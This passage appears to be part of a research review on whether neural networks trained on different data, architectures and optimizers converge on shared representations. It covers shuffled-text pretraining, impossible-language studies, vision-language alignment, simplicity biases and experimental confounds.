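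Embeddings from the four guides placed 39 objects near their true positions in the sky, with an average cosine similarity of 0.55, compared with 0.22 when the positions were shuffled. Mistral Large 2, a language model with 123 billion weights, reached 0.92. In simulations, 32 to 64 times as much text like the guides was enough to reach that level. However, the researchers chose the guides because their co-occurrences matched the sky, so the embeddings should also match it somewhat. About one of the 24 books would have passed the test by chance.

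The stars' positions don't depend on anyone writing about them, but they shape a text only when the writer goes through the sky region by region, and most text about the same stars isn't organized that way. The months combine a physical cycle with a human calendar. The symmetry of Bach's chords comes from a musical practice, and the kinks in the curve of years reflect how much people have written about the world wars.

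All of this belongs to the world as the world contrast uses the term, because writers are part of the process that generates the text. The natural abstraction hypothesis makes a stronger claim about the systems that the writers describe. Comparing text from the northern and southern hemispheres could separate the two. In Australian text, *beach* should be associated with January, so the seasonal words would turn half a circle relative to the months, but the months would keep their order. Altering a text can show that a representation depends on the text's statistics, but finding out where those statistics come from requires other records of the same events, such as photographs.

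### Pretraining on shuffled sentences

Researchers began retraining language models on altered text for a different reason, to find out how much the models rely on grammar. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa, a transformer that learns to fill in missing words, on several versions of a collection of books and Wikipedia articles. In some versions they shuffled single words within each sentence, and in others they kept groups of two, three or four words together. In another they sampled words by frequency but kept names of people and places intact. They trained three models on each version, using different random seeds.

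The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three tests. In the paraphrase test, the network decides whether two sentences with nearly the same words mean the same thing. In the inference test, it decides whether one sentence follows from another. The networks were trained further on examples in normal order before these two tests, but not before the verb test, which measured only whether they gave a singular or a plural verb the higher probability.

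| Training text | Paraphrase | Inference | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural order | 94.5 | 86.1 | 91.2 |
| Groups of up to four words shuffled | 94.3 | 83.8 | 66.9 |
| Single words shuffled | 89.7 | 82.6 | 59.0 |
| Words sampled by frequency | 58.6 | 71.9 | 65.4 |
| Untrained | 56.6 | 65.7 | not reported |

Across the tests scored by accuracy, shuffling single words lowered the average score by only 3.3 points, while sampling words by frequency lowered it by about 18. Sinha and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence explains most of the benefit of pretraining. But on the verb test, networks trained on any of the altered versions did far worse than those trained on natural text. Further training on normal sentences can supply some of the missing information about word order, so good results afterward don't show that the networks had this information before.

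The alteration may also remove less than intended. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, found that networks trained on shuffled text retain some information about the natural order. Even when the text is split into pieces of words and those pieces are shuffled, a sentence's length is still related to which words it is likely to contain. Experimenters should therefore measure what survives an alteration before attributing any remaining agreement to the learner.

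These studies measured what the networks could do, not how closely their representations agreed.

### Impossible languages

Noam Chomsky and other linguists have claimed that language models learn languages impossible for humans as easily as they learn real ones. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mission* by altering English and training GPT-2 small, an early transformer from OpenAI, on each version with five random seeds. One version shuffled every sentence at random. Another used a fixed shuffle for each sentence length, which a reader who knew the rule could undo. Others reversed sentences or moved a marker for singular or plural to four words after the verb.

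In the comparison of shuffled languages, GPT-2 learned unaltered English most easily. Random shuffles were hardest, followed by fixed shuffles of whole sentences and then by shuffles within short stretches. Reversing sentences or displacing markers made much less difference. Removing GPT-2's explicit information about word position did not change the main findings.

Kallini and colleagues also examined the networks that had learned different rules for the marker. They gave the networks a sentence with a singular subject, replaced some of the activations with those from the same sentence with a plural subject, and checked whether the predicted marker changed. In all three versions, information about number stayed at the subject's position until about the third layer, then moved to the position just before the marker. So networks of the same type used the same mechanism for different rules.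 This may be due to their architecture, or it may be due to the rest of English, which did not change when the marker was moved.

*Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports perplexity for GPT-2 and for larger models from Meta (Llama) and Alibaba (Qwen). Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing among at each step. GPT-2's perplexity was 23.2 on English, 36.8 on a fixed shuffle and 42.7 on random shuffles. The table gives the percentage increase over English.

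| Alteration | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even positions first, then odd | 30.3 | 15.0 | 13.3 | 10.1 |
| Fixed shuffle for each length | 58.3 | 36.6 | 21.8 | 17.0 |
| Random shuffle | 83.9 | 91.8 | 33.6 | 39.3 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models learn impossible languages almost as well as possible ones, as long as the alteration preserves meaning. But perplexity increased less for the smallest Qwen model than for a Llama model six times its size, so size can't be the whole explanation. The larger models had already learned from huge amounts of normal text before they were trained on the altered versions, so their results show how well an existing model adapts, not what it would learn from altered text alone. The model families also split words into pieces differently, which makes their perplexities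 hard to compare.

The preference for real languages also becomes less clear beyond English. *Anything Goes?* (2025) found that GPT-2 usually learned a language better than its altered versions, but its performance did not separate real languages as a group from impossible ones. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) reported that GPT-2 failed to distinguish real languages from impossible ones across many new alterations and languages.

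A few studies also vary the architecture. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), the differences between languages were considerably smaller for LSTMs than for GPT-2. This suggests an interaction between world and learner, but the experiment trained only one LSTM on each language. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) proposes trying more architectures and objectives. These comparisons, too, measure only how well networks learn.

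*Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closest to measuring agreement after retraining. It compared how models trained on forward, backward and permuted text represent the same passages. The forward and backward models resembled each other more than either resembled the permuted model, and all the similarities decreased in deeper layers. The first result fits the theory of Karkada and colleagues, because reversing a text preserves the distance between any two words, so it also preserves how often they occur together within a window. However, the study varied only the text, not the type of learner. No published study appears to have trained different architectures on the same altered data and measured how closely their representations agree.

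### When altered data are harder to learn

Such a study would have the same problem as the parity world. Altered data are often harder to learn, so low agreement may only reflect poor learning. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) makes a similar objection to work on impossible languages, arguing that the ones that are hard to learn are simply more complex or more random.

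Randomly shuffling the words in a sentence can add uncertainty that no amount of training removes. Ten different words have 3,628,800 possible orders, so a shuffle can add up to 21.8 bits of uncertainty to a ten-word sentence, or about 2.2 bits per word. A reversible alteration that keeps each sentence's length gives every altered sentence the same probability as the original, so the entropy (the average uncertainty that even an ideal predictor faces) stays the same, both for whole sentences and per word.

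Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, used reversible alterations of English to find out what makes a language hard besides its entropy. Languages with equal entropy can differ greatly in how far back a learner has to look. Suppose two coin tosses produce *x* and *y*, which one language writes as *xxyy* and another as *xyxy*. Both strings contain two bits of information. A reader who knows the position but remembers only the previous letter can predict the second and fourth letters of *xxyy*, which leaves two bits of uncertainty in total. The same reader can't predict any letter of *xyxy*, so the total uncertainty is four bits.

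Their measure of this difference is *m*-local entropy, the average uncertainty about the next symbol given only the *m* − 1 symbols before it. Transformers and LSTMs both did worse as local entropy rose, even though overall entropy stayed constant. The same trend appeared in artificial languages generated by random finite-state machines, whose entropies could be calculated exactly. Both architectures therefore favour languages in which nearby symbols help predict each other. This shared inductive bias could make them agree about local structure, but also make both fail when an alteration moves related words apart.

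Matching entropy is thus not enough, and experimenters should also match the loss (prediction error) that the networks reach. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a transformer and an LSTM agree at 0.70 after full training on English but at 0.45 after training on a fixed shuffle of it, where their losses are higher. The experimenter can then compare copies of the English networks saved earlier in training, when each had the same loss as its counterpart trained on shuffled text. If these copies agree at 0.68, poor learning explains very little of the drop, but if they agree at about 0.45, it could explain all of it.

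This comparison works directly only when both texts have the same entropy. A random shuffle raises the entropy, so equal losses would mean the network had learned more of what there was to learn in the shuffled text. The right quantity to match is the loss minus the entropy, which an experimenter can calculate in a synthetic world but not for ordinary English.

Stopping early has a drawback too. Karkada and colleagues cite evidence that language models learn which pairs of words occur together before they learn more complex patterns. A half-trained English network may therefore have learned much about co-occurrence but little about order, like a network fully trained on shuffled sentences. The experimenter can check for this by matching the losses in other ways, such as training the English networks on less text or the shuffled ones for longer. If agreement on the shuffled text is still lower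 with each method, the missing structure is the more likely cause.

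## Do networks trained on different kinds of data about the same things agree?

Photographs record the same things that people write about. A vision model receives grids of brightness values and a language model receives pieces of words, so shared spelling or shared textures cannot make them agree. A shared inductive bias is not enough either, because a preference for simple layouts, for example, does not determine which picture belongs with which word. If both networks represent dogs as close to wolves and far from jellyfish, their data must have a common cause, and the obvious candidate is the animals. Agreement between modalities therefore looks like the strongest evidence that convergence comes from the structure of the world.

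### People choose both the pictures and the words

Human interests, as well as the structure of the world, can make networks trained on photographs and networks trained on text agree. People took the photographs and wrote the text, and they tend to find the same things worth recording. A birthday cake spends most of its time in a shop or a fridge, but people photograph it and write about it with its candles lit. Networks trained on either record will link cakes more closely to candles than to fridges, and their agreement will partly reflect what interests people.

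These choices, like writers' habits, count as part of the world in a world contrast. But agreement that comes from them does not support the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is about the cakes themselves.

Human choices also shape the captions used in the tests. A caption describes what its picture shows and leaves out most of what only text can convey. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) found that vision and language models agreed more on captions that score well on a proxy for human preference. People probably prefer accurate captions, so the higher agreement could come from human choices or from what the pictures show.

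Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested how much the agreement depends on using a small set of neatly matched image-text pairs. The fraction of an item's ten nearest neighbours that a vision model and a language model shared fell from 0.135 with 1,024 Wikipedia pairs to 0.008 with 15 million candidates. Two vision models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 as the collections grew. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. In a large one, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

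Agreement between vision and language was stable when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the collection as the collection grew. The models therefore share broad categories much more than fine distinctions. Comparisons of text with video and of text with sound showed the same pattern in collections of up to 100,000 items.

Huh and colleagues found that agreement between vision and language models rises as captions become more detailed. Koepke and colleagues tested captions of up to 500 words, written by Google's Gemini, and found that agreement stopped rising at 100 to 250 words. Measured by CKA, agreement between vision and language models was then 83–92% of the agreement among vision models. Measured by the rank correlation between all the distances, it was only 51–58%. Within single categories of object, the latter figure was 77–85%, so fine detail alone doesn't explain the disagreement.

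People also name and photograph broad categories, so both causes would lead networks to agree about them. A camera that took pictures at random moments would remove the photographer's choices, but people would still write the captions.

### Two modalities made of random bits

Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, built two synthetic modalities that involve neither a photographer nor a writer. Each example consists of random bits, some shared by both modalities and some unique to each. The plain modality presents its bits unchanged, while the transformed modality first passes its bits through a random network meant to scramble them without losing information. The more layers this network has, the less the two modalities resemble each other.

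A separate network for each modality, called an encoder, learns to predict the same label, which depends on eight of the bits. The experimenters vary how many of those eight are unique to one modality, from none to all. The encoder for the plain modality has one layer, and those for the transformed modality have one to ten.

A small example based on the paper's own shows how changing the label can affect whether the encoders agree. Bit *s* appears in both modalities, *a* only in the plain one and *b* only in the transformed one. If the label is 1 whenever *s* or *a* is 1, the transformed modality's encoder can use only *s* and gets a quarter of the cases wrong. If the label is 1 whenever *a* or *b* is 1, *s* doesn't help either encoder predict it. The plain modality's encoder learns *a* and the transformed modality's encoder learns *b*. Because *a* and *b* are independent, the encoders need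 not agree about anything, even though both still receive *s*.

In this example, the inputs share the same information throughout, and only the task changes. The full experiment seems to work the same way. *To Align or Not to Align* (Fang, Zhang and Chan, 2025) reused the construction and described eight shared features and four unique ones. If so, the experiment shows how agreement depends on the shared information that the task rewards, not on all the information the modalities share.

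The highest agreement any encoder reached, measured by CKA, fell as the label used more unique bits. The other relationships also depended on the label.

| Relationship | Label uses mostly shared bits | Label uses mostly unique bits |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement and depth of the transformation | Agreement falls with depth | Less consistent |
| Agreement and depth of the encoder | Agreement rises with depth | Weak, sometimes negative |
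| Agreement and accuracy | Strongly positive | Near zero on average, sometimes negative |
| Accuracy and depth of the encoder | Strongly positive | Strongly positive |

When the label depended mostly on shared bits, agreement was highest if the encoder had many more layers than the transformation, apparently because the extra layers let it undo the scrambling. When the label depended mostly on unique bits, deeper encoders were still more accurate, but agreement did not reliably increase. A larger network can therefore get better at its task without converging if the task depends on information found only in its own modality.

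Searching over layers for the best score is unlikely to be the main cause of the rise with encoder depth. It could explain part of the rise, since a ten-layer encoder allows ten comparisons to a one-layer encoder's one. But that advantage would exist whatever the label, and the rise largely disappeared when the label used unique bits.

In this experiment, both networks in each pair learned from the same world. It therefore fills only the same-world cells of a world-by-learner design and can't compare them with pairs trained on different worlds. Within those cells, it crosses the label, the depth of the transformation and the depth of the encoder, with five seeds, and there is a clear interaction between the label and encoder depth. All the encoders are plain fully connected networks, so the experiment doesn't test whether a different architecture would agree as well.

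The encoders also have the label in common. If the label depends only on shared bits, two accurate encoders must agree about it in their final layers, as in the parity world. The same is true of one of the study's tests on real data, which pairs pictures of handwritten digits with recordings of spoken ones. The digit is all that a picture and its recording have in common, and it is also the label people supplied for both. Agreement and accuracy had correlations of 0.94 and 0.97 in this test. On four video datasets about emotion, humour and sarcasm, where speech, faces and words carry different information, the correlations ranged from −0.38 to 0.53.

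Tjandrasuwita and colleagues also damaged the Wikipedia pairs by deleting characters from the captions and replacing pixels with noise. Agreement between public vision and language models fell as the damage increased. The researchers treat the damage as unique information, but it mostly destroys shared information. It also gives the models unfamiliar inputs, which could lower agreement by themselves, so the synthetic bits are the better test of how unique information affects agreement.

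### Colours in photographs and in sentences

The colour experiment by Huh and colleagues was an early attempt to compare modalities on natural data without paired captions. For the photographs, they used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, and took 300,000 pairs of pixels that were at most four pixels apart. They divided the possible colours into a grid and counted how often each pair of colours occurred together. They treated two colours as similar if they occurred together more often than chance would predict.

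For language, they used 20 colour words and a survey in which 51 people had named 330 colour samples. They put each word into three short sentences, such as one saying that something is that colour, and fed these to two versions of RoBERTa. They used the distances between the resulting activations to measure how similar the colours were. For human perception, they used CIELAB, a coordinate system designed so that equal steps look like equal changes in colour.

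They then placed the colours in three dimensions according to each set of similarities, and rotated, resized and if necessary mirrored each layout to match CIELAB. The layouts looked roughly alike, but they compared them by eye, without an agreement score or a chance level.

The experiment also used only counts for the photographs, not a neural network, so it compares the statistics of pictures with the representations of language models. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours because surfaces tend to have one colour and light changes gradually across them. Counts from almost any smooth picture would place orange between red and yellow, whatever objects it showed, so the match with perception may depend on very little of the structure of the world.

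The language side adapts *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021), which used 18 colour words and fitted a linear map from activations to CIELAB. Huh and colleagues avoided the map because it can easily overfit so few words. They also left object names out of the sentences, since many objects have typical colours.

Later work disputes what the language models have learned. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that the arrangement of colour words was partly the same across languages. However, it only weakly matched CIELAB, and the match did not last through the layers. The paper calls this "distributional universality", meaning that the languages agree because their speakers use colour words in similar ways. If so, the agreement comes more from how people talk about colour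 than from how colours look. The results may also depend on what the models are compared with. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) notes that studies have used colour coordinates, similarity judgements and named categories, which capture different aspects of perception.

### Agreement that exists before training

Even a positive score on paired pictures and captions need not come from learning. In *It's a (Blind) Match!*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) measured neighbour overlap between a vision model and a language model on captioned photographs, then assigned more and more of the captions to the wrong pictures. The overlap fell steadily, which they took as evidence that a picture and its own caption have similar relations to other items.

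They then replaced the vision model with untrained networks, using 20 random seeds, and also with raw pixel values. The overlap was lower but fell in the same way.

The shape of the fall follows from the arithmetic. Two items remain correctly related only if neither caption has moved. If a fraction *f* of the captions has moved, that is true of about (1 − *f*)² of the pairs, so

overlap after shuffling ≈ *c* + (1 − *f*)² (*s* − *c*)

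where *s* is the overlap before shuffling and *c* is the chance level. An overlap that starts at 0.20, with chance at 0.01, drops to about 0.06 when half the captions have moved. Any score that starts above chance will fall along this curve, so only its starting height is informative.

The raw pixels' score reflects similarity already present in the inputs. Photographs of grazing animals tend to be green and their captions tend to mention fields, so pictures with similar colours often have similar captions. Schnaus and colleagues found that untrained networks roughly preserve the distances between pictures, so these networks agree with the language model too. They scored below the raw pixels because they distort those distances slightly.

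This agreement comes from the world, since fields are green whether or not a network learns anything, but it is not evidence that training leads networks to the same representation. Only the part of a score that exceeds the scores of both the untrained network and the raw pixels could be evidence of that.

In the study's main experiment, which is more demanding, a program matches ten classes of picture to their names, using the distances between the classes in a vision model and between the names in a language model. The best vision model reached 80% accuracy on one collection and 100% on another, compared with 10% by chance. However, the experimenters had averaged the pictures in each class using labels that people had assigned. When a program grouped the pictures without labels, the best accuracy was 51%. The human labels therefore made the matching much easier, though a good deal of agreement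 remained without them.

### One simulator and two renderers

A better experiment would use one simulated world and two renderers, programs that turn its hidden state into different kinds of data. Suppose the hidden state is a point with four coordinates. Each coordinate takes one of twelve values arranged in a ring, and at every step it moves one place forward or back, or stays where it is, independently of the others. One renderer produces pictures and the other produces sounds, and each depends on two of the coordinates.

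Each of the 144 combinations of two values gets its own random pattern of pixels or burst of noise. Neighbouring positions look and sound no more alike than distant ones, so a network can discover the rings only by learning which pictures, or which sounds, tend to follow one another. Each network trains only on its own stream, without captions or labels.

The experiment varies how many coordinates the two renderers have in common (two, one or none). Each renderer always shows two coordinates, so this changes what the streams share but not how much information either contains. Damaging or lengthening captions, by contrast, changes both.

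The idealized world of Huh and colleagues gives a prediction for each setting. Suppose a contrastive learner trains on pairs of observations a fixed number of steps apart, with that number large enough for every combination to occur. Its similarities should then equal the pointwise mutual information, which is a sum of one term per coordinate if the coordinates are independent. The experimenter can correlate the picture network's similarities with the sound network's, using only pairs of positions that differ in all four coordinates.

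| Coordinates in common | Ideal learners | Raw inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 | about 0 |
| One | 0.5 | about 0 |
| None | 0 | about 0 |

This would also test a conjecture by Huh and colleagues. They suggest that when modalities contain different information, the shared information limits how closely their representations can agree, and that this limit may or may not matter in practice. The experimenter would know the limit in this experiment.

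A second world keeps every picture and sound but shuffles the order of the values around each ring, so that only the structure differs. A picture network trained in one world should agree with a sound network trained in the same world, but not with one trained in the other. Training both transformers and recurrent networks on each renderer would complete the factorial design. A further version, in which neighbouring positions do look and sound alike, would show how much similar inputs add to the agreement.

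The same simulator can measure the effect of human selection. With the dial set to none, the pictures depend on coordinates 1 and 2 and the sounds on coordinates 3 and 4. The experimenter then imitates a caption writer by testing the networks only on moments when coordinates 1 and 3 happen to have the same value. For ideal learners, this selection raises the correlation from 0 to 0.5, although the pictures and sounds share no information and neither network has changed.

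## What could still explain agreement after every factor has been varied?

A factorial experiment can detect only the effects of what it varies. If every learner is a smooth network trained by gradient descent, the experiment can miss a cause common to all such networks, no matter how many worlds and architectures it includes. Its contrasts would reveal a bias that made representations alike in every world, but not a shared bias that led all learners to the same solution within each world and to different solutions across worlds. That second kind of bias would produce a large world contrast.

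### Two ways to order the same road

The twelve towns on the ring are numbered from 0 to 11 in road order. One program stores these numbers. Another multiplies each number by five and keeps the remainder after dividing by 12, which puts the towns in the order 0, 5, 10, 3, 8, 1, 6, 11, 4, 9, 2, 7. Both programs can generate every sentence about distances, because multiplying by five again restores the original numbers. The programs differ only in the rule that turns a separation on the stored circle into an answer.

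| Places apart on the stored circle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops, if the program stores the road order | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Stops, if it stores the five-step order | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 6 |

Suppose all our learners are biased toward the simpler rule, in which the answer grows steadily with the separation. A transformer and a recurrent network then both store the road order as a circle, and their linear CKA is 1. If we shuffle the towns, both switch to the new road order. Circles in unrelated orders have a CKA of about 0.18 on average, so the world contrast is about 0.82. Swapping two towns also moves the representations as predicted.

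A learner without that preference could store the five-step order and answer every question correctly. Its CKA with the others would be 0, and no town would have either of the two nearest neighbours it has in their representations. The road limits which orders give correct answers, and the preference determines which of those orders is learned. An experimenter who never tried such a learner would attribute the agreement entirely to the road.

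Real networks can also settle on a solution because of how they are built. Zhang and colleagues trained ReLU networks on polynomials. These networks can approximate polynomials as closely as we like within the training range, but they continued the curves wrongly outside it. Replacing half of the ReLUs in each layer with functions that return their input or its square greatly reduced the error. If several ReLU networks agreed on how a curve continues, the most likely reason would be that they all use ReLU.

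### Agreement produced by the optimizer

Ziyin and Chuang (2025) make the clearest theoretical case for a cause on the learner's side in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*. They study deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. Fixed invertible matrices before and after the trained layers stand for the rest of a larger network. Two such networks may differ in depth, width and fixed matrices, and each may receive the same data through its own invertible linear transformation. Both learn the same labels, which are a linear function of the untransformed data plus noise that doesn't depend on the data. Each network must be wide enough to represent that function.

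Most of the perfect solutions to this problem differ from one another in their hidden representations. If the weights *W*₂*W*₁ give the right outputs, so do (*W*₂*T*)(*T*⁻¹*W*₁) for any invertible matrix *T*. *T* cancels in the output but stretches or skews the hidden representation.

Stochastic gradient descent breaks the tie. It adjusts the weights in finite steps, using a few examples at a time, and earlier work showed that this is roughly equivalent to minimizing

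loss + *η* × (average squared size of the gradient on single examples)

where *η* is the step size. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs that copies its inputs, with independent inputs and noise of variance one. If the hidden layer copies the inputs unchanged, the average squared gradient is 32. If it doubles one input and halves the other, and the output layer undoes this, the average is 68. Both networks compute the same function, but their hidden layers have a CKA of only 0.75, and the optimizer favours the first.

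Ziyin and Chuang prove that, in the limit of small *η*, if both networks minimize this combined quantity, every layer of one matches every layer of the other up to rotation and scale. The common representation depends on the function that determines the labels and on the statistics of the data and noise, so it changes with the world. A crossed experiment on these networks could therefore find a large world contrast.

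Yet the perfect agreement disappears if we change only the training procedure. Under gradient flow, an idealized version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, some relations between layers keep their initial values, so networks that start with different weights end up with different representations. If we add weight decay, a penalty on large weights, each network's hidden layers retain traces of how its own inputs were mixed.

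Ziyin and Chuang attribute the agreement to symmetry rather than to capacity, simplicity or the number of tasks, because all the solutions compute the same function. This is right if simplicity is a property of the function a network computes. But the optimizer still selects solutions with small gradients and activations, which one could reasonably call a bias toward simple weights.

The proof describes the minimum of an approximate objective and doesn't show that training reaches it, although Ziyin and Chuang cite experiments in which deep linear networks did reach perfect alignment. The result fails if the remaining error depends on the input, as it generally would when the true function is nonlinear. It also implies that all layers of a network are alike, but the transformers trained on Mess3 had one fractal halfway through a layer and a different one at the end. So the theorem shows that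 a shared optimizer can be enough to produce agreement, but not that it is the cause of agreement in ordinary networks.

It does make an unusual, testable prediction. Mixing the inputs differently for each network should leave agreement intact, but mixing the labels differently should break it. Ziyin and Chuang say nobody has confirmed this yet.

### Preferences that exist before training

Architecture also biases networks toward certain functions. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) measured this bias without training. They gave networks random weights, computed their outputs over a grid of inputs, and measured how rapidly the outputs varied and how well they compressed. Almost all ReLU networks computed simple functions, regardless of depth or weight size. With tanh or sine activations, complexity rose steeply with both depth and weight size. Skip connections, which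 carry a layer's input past it, made the functions simpler, while multiplying activations together, as attention does, made them more complex.

This preference carried over to trained networks. In one experiment, each picture showed a handwritten digit beside a band of colour, and either could predict the label. Teney and colleagues multiplied the inputs to tanh, Gaussian or sine activations by a constant that controls how complex a function the network favours. Networks that favoured simple functions relied on the colour, while those with an intermediate setting learned the digit best. The pictures and labels never changed, so networks that all favour simple functions could agree about colour because of their activation functions.

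Changing the optimizer may not remove the bias. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) analyses a learner that picks weights at random from all the settings that fit the training data, with no bias toward any of them. This learner still generalizes when a small network explains the data, although nobody could run it on a network of realistic size.

For example, in a network with five inputs, ten hidden neurons and weights of −1, 0 or 1, a function that needs only two of the neurons leaves eight spare. If the spare neurons' outgoing weights are zero, each can have any of 3⁵ = 243 sets of incoming weights, so about 10¹⁹ settings compute the same function. A function that needs all ten neurons has no spare ones whose weights can vary this way, so a random draw is much less likely to produce it.

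Madhow and Wang extend this argument to deep ReLU networks with continuous weights. Suppose a network of width *w* and depth *d* closely approximates the true function. Then a network of width *W* and depth *D*, drawn at random from those that fit *n* examples, errs on at most a fraction of about *wdWD*/*n* of new inputs, ignoring logarithmic factors. A weaker guarantee holds even when an adversary has corrupted some of the labels.

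However, the theorem is about outputs. In the counting example, the spare neurons respond differently in every draw, so two random networks could compute the same function with quite different representations. The architecture could therefore explain why networks favour simple functions, while the optimizer could explain why their hidden layers agree.

Experiments on randomly sampling weights have produced conflicting results. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) describes one in which networks found by guessing weights until they fit the training data generalized as well as networks trained by gradient descent, and improved with width. In another, by Peleg and Hein, the guessed networks generalized worse than the trained ones, and width didn't help them.

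It is also unsettled whether a preference for simple models leads to the truth. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that classical learning theory proves a link between generalization and the simplicity of a class of models. Newer accounts appeal to the simplicity of individual models without such a proof.

### Do learners without gradient descent agree?

Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, taught a network which attributes belong to which plants and animals, using either gradient-based training or evolutionary search. The evolutionary search used no gradients; it repeatedly kept the best networks and added random noise to their weights. Under both methods, the hidden layer separated plants from animals first, then divided each group further. This order can be predicted from the data,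 because the broadest distinctions account for most of the pattern in the table of attributes.

This is good evidence that gradient descent isn't needed for that order of learning. But the networks had the same architecture, so they could still have shared its biases. The study also compared the distances between categories over time rather than scoring the agreement between two networks.

Networks that compute the same thing can also differ internally. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied networks that turn a pixel's coordinates into its colour, so one picture shows a network's entire behaviour. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people evolved pictures by choosing which ones to breed. Kumar and colleagues trained another network by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The evolved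 network mostly kept separate features in separate parts, while the trained one split single features into disconnected pieces that interfered with one another.

The optimizer may not be responsible for the trained network's disorder. Picbreeder had no fixed target, while the trained network had to reproduce one picture, and Kumar and colleagues say that evolution towards a fixed target would probably produce the same disorder. The architectures of Picbreeder's networks also grew during evolution. The comparison therefore changes too many things at once to show why the two networks differ.

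*Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compared functional MRI scans of people with a convolutional network trained by four learning rules, including backpropagation (the usual way to calculate gradients). In the first visual area, at the higher of two image resolutions, an untrained version of the network matched the brain slightly better than the one trained by backpropagation. In an area that responds to objects, three of the rules did better than no training, with no detectable difference among them. The benefit of training there didn't depend on backpropagation, but all the networks shared an architecture.

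Kernel methods differ more from networks. They predict from a weighted sum of similarities between a new input and the training examples. However, the experimenter chooses the similarity function in advance, so a standard kernel method has the same table of similarities in every world. We could compare its predictions with a network's, but not its representation, because it doesn't learn one.

Bayesian program induction, which searches for programs that explain the data, is more useful here. It starts with a prior, which assigns each program a probability before seeing any data. The prior usually gives shorter programs higher probabilities, which makes the simplicity bias explicit. Applied to the ring, it would favour the road order, because the five-step program needs an extra instruction. If the method agreed with a transformer, that would rule out gradient descent as the cause, but not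 simplicity. However, the experimenter can rewrite the prior, unlike a network's bias, and then check how much evidence the learner needs to return to the road order.

Removing the simplicity bias isn't a good solution. Teney and colleagues built a network that favours no particular frequency. With random weights, its output looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but they found it practically useless. An experimenter who compares only successful learners would exclude it.

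### Can the natural abstraction hypothesis still fail?

A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis can accept all this. If every capable learner needs a bias towards economical models, that bias is part of why learners converge, and the hypothesis already includes it. In the comments on *Abstractions are not Natural*, one defender adds that doing without natural abstractions could take exponentially more computation or data.

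*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) supports the idea that convergence needs some restriction on the learner. A transducer is a model with hidden states that receives actions and produces outputs. A transducer with two states can produce an alternating sequence of 0s and 1s, but so can one with four states in a cycle. These two models are easy to reconcile by merging states. For some behaviours, though, the structures of unrestricted transducers remain far apart even when the comparison tolerates errors.

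However, if we allow only the smallest linear transducers, whose states are vectors and whose updates are linear, then two that behave almost identically both map approximately onto a common model. The error in these mappings grows in proportion to the difference in behaviour. This result covers a broad class of behaviours, but it applies to neural networks only if they contain models of this kind.

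A fair test requires experimenters to define "capable" in advance. The defender's point about resources implies that they should measure accuracy on new tasks, computation and data, all without looking inside the learner. A learner that matched the others on all three but relied on different latent variables would be a counterexample.

The two skull networks aren't yet a counterexample to convergence, because their outputs match on only one picture. Kumar and colleagues suspect that internal disorder makes a network worse at generalizing and learning. If the trained network, despite its disorder, could learn a series of related pictures as quickly as the evolved one, convergence would be harder to defend.

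The defender also predicts that natural abstractions form a discrete set, so learners shouldn't use a continuum of them. Increasing Teney and colleagues' constant could test this by showing whether a network's representation jumps between a few stable forms or drifts smoothly through many. Smooth drift at equal accuracy and resource use would count against the hypothesis.

Another difficulty is that the bias a learner needs depends on the world. In one of Teney and colleagues' tasks, the label depends on the remainder when a sum of integers is divided by 10, 7 or 4. ReLU networks could fit the training examples for all three versions but generalized only on the first, where the label changes most slowly. Some networks with a suitable bias towards complexity solved all three. Capable learners therefore don't need the same bias in every possible world, so the hypothesis depends on the empirical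 claim that simplicity works in the physical world. Experiments on synthetic worlds alone cannot establish that claim.

### Other confounds and their controls

Networks usually agree less when some have trained more successfully than others, but they can agree more when all of them have failed to learn the same distinctions. Two networks that have learned only to separate plants from animals could have a CKA of 1, then diverge as they learn finer categories. Experimenters should therefore compare networks at several matched levels of loss, including the lowest that all of them reach.

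Excluding failed runs can create agreement. Suppose five of ten networks store the road order and five store the five-step order, with perfect agreement within each group and none between them. Average pairwise agreement is 20/45, or 0.44. If the second group trains more slowly and misses the cutoff for success, agreement among the remaining networks is 1. Researchers can control for this by fixing the cutoff before training, reporting how many runs fail in each condition, and giving the results with and without the failed runs.

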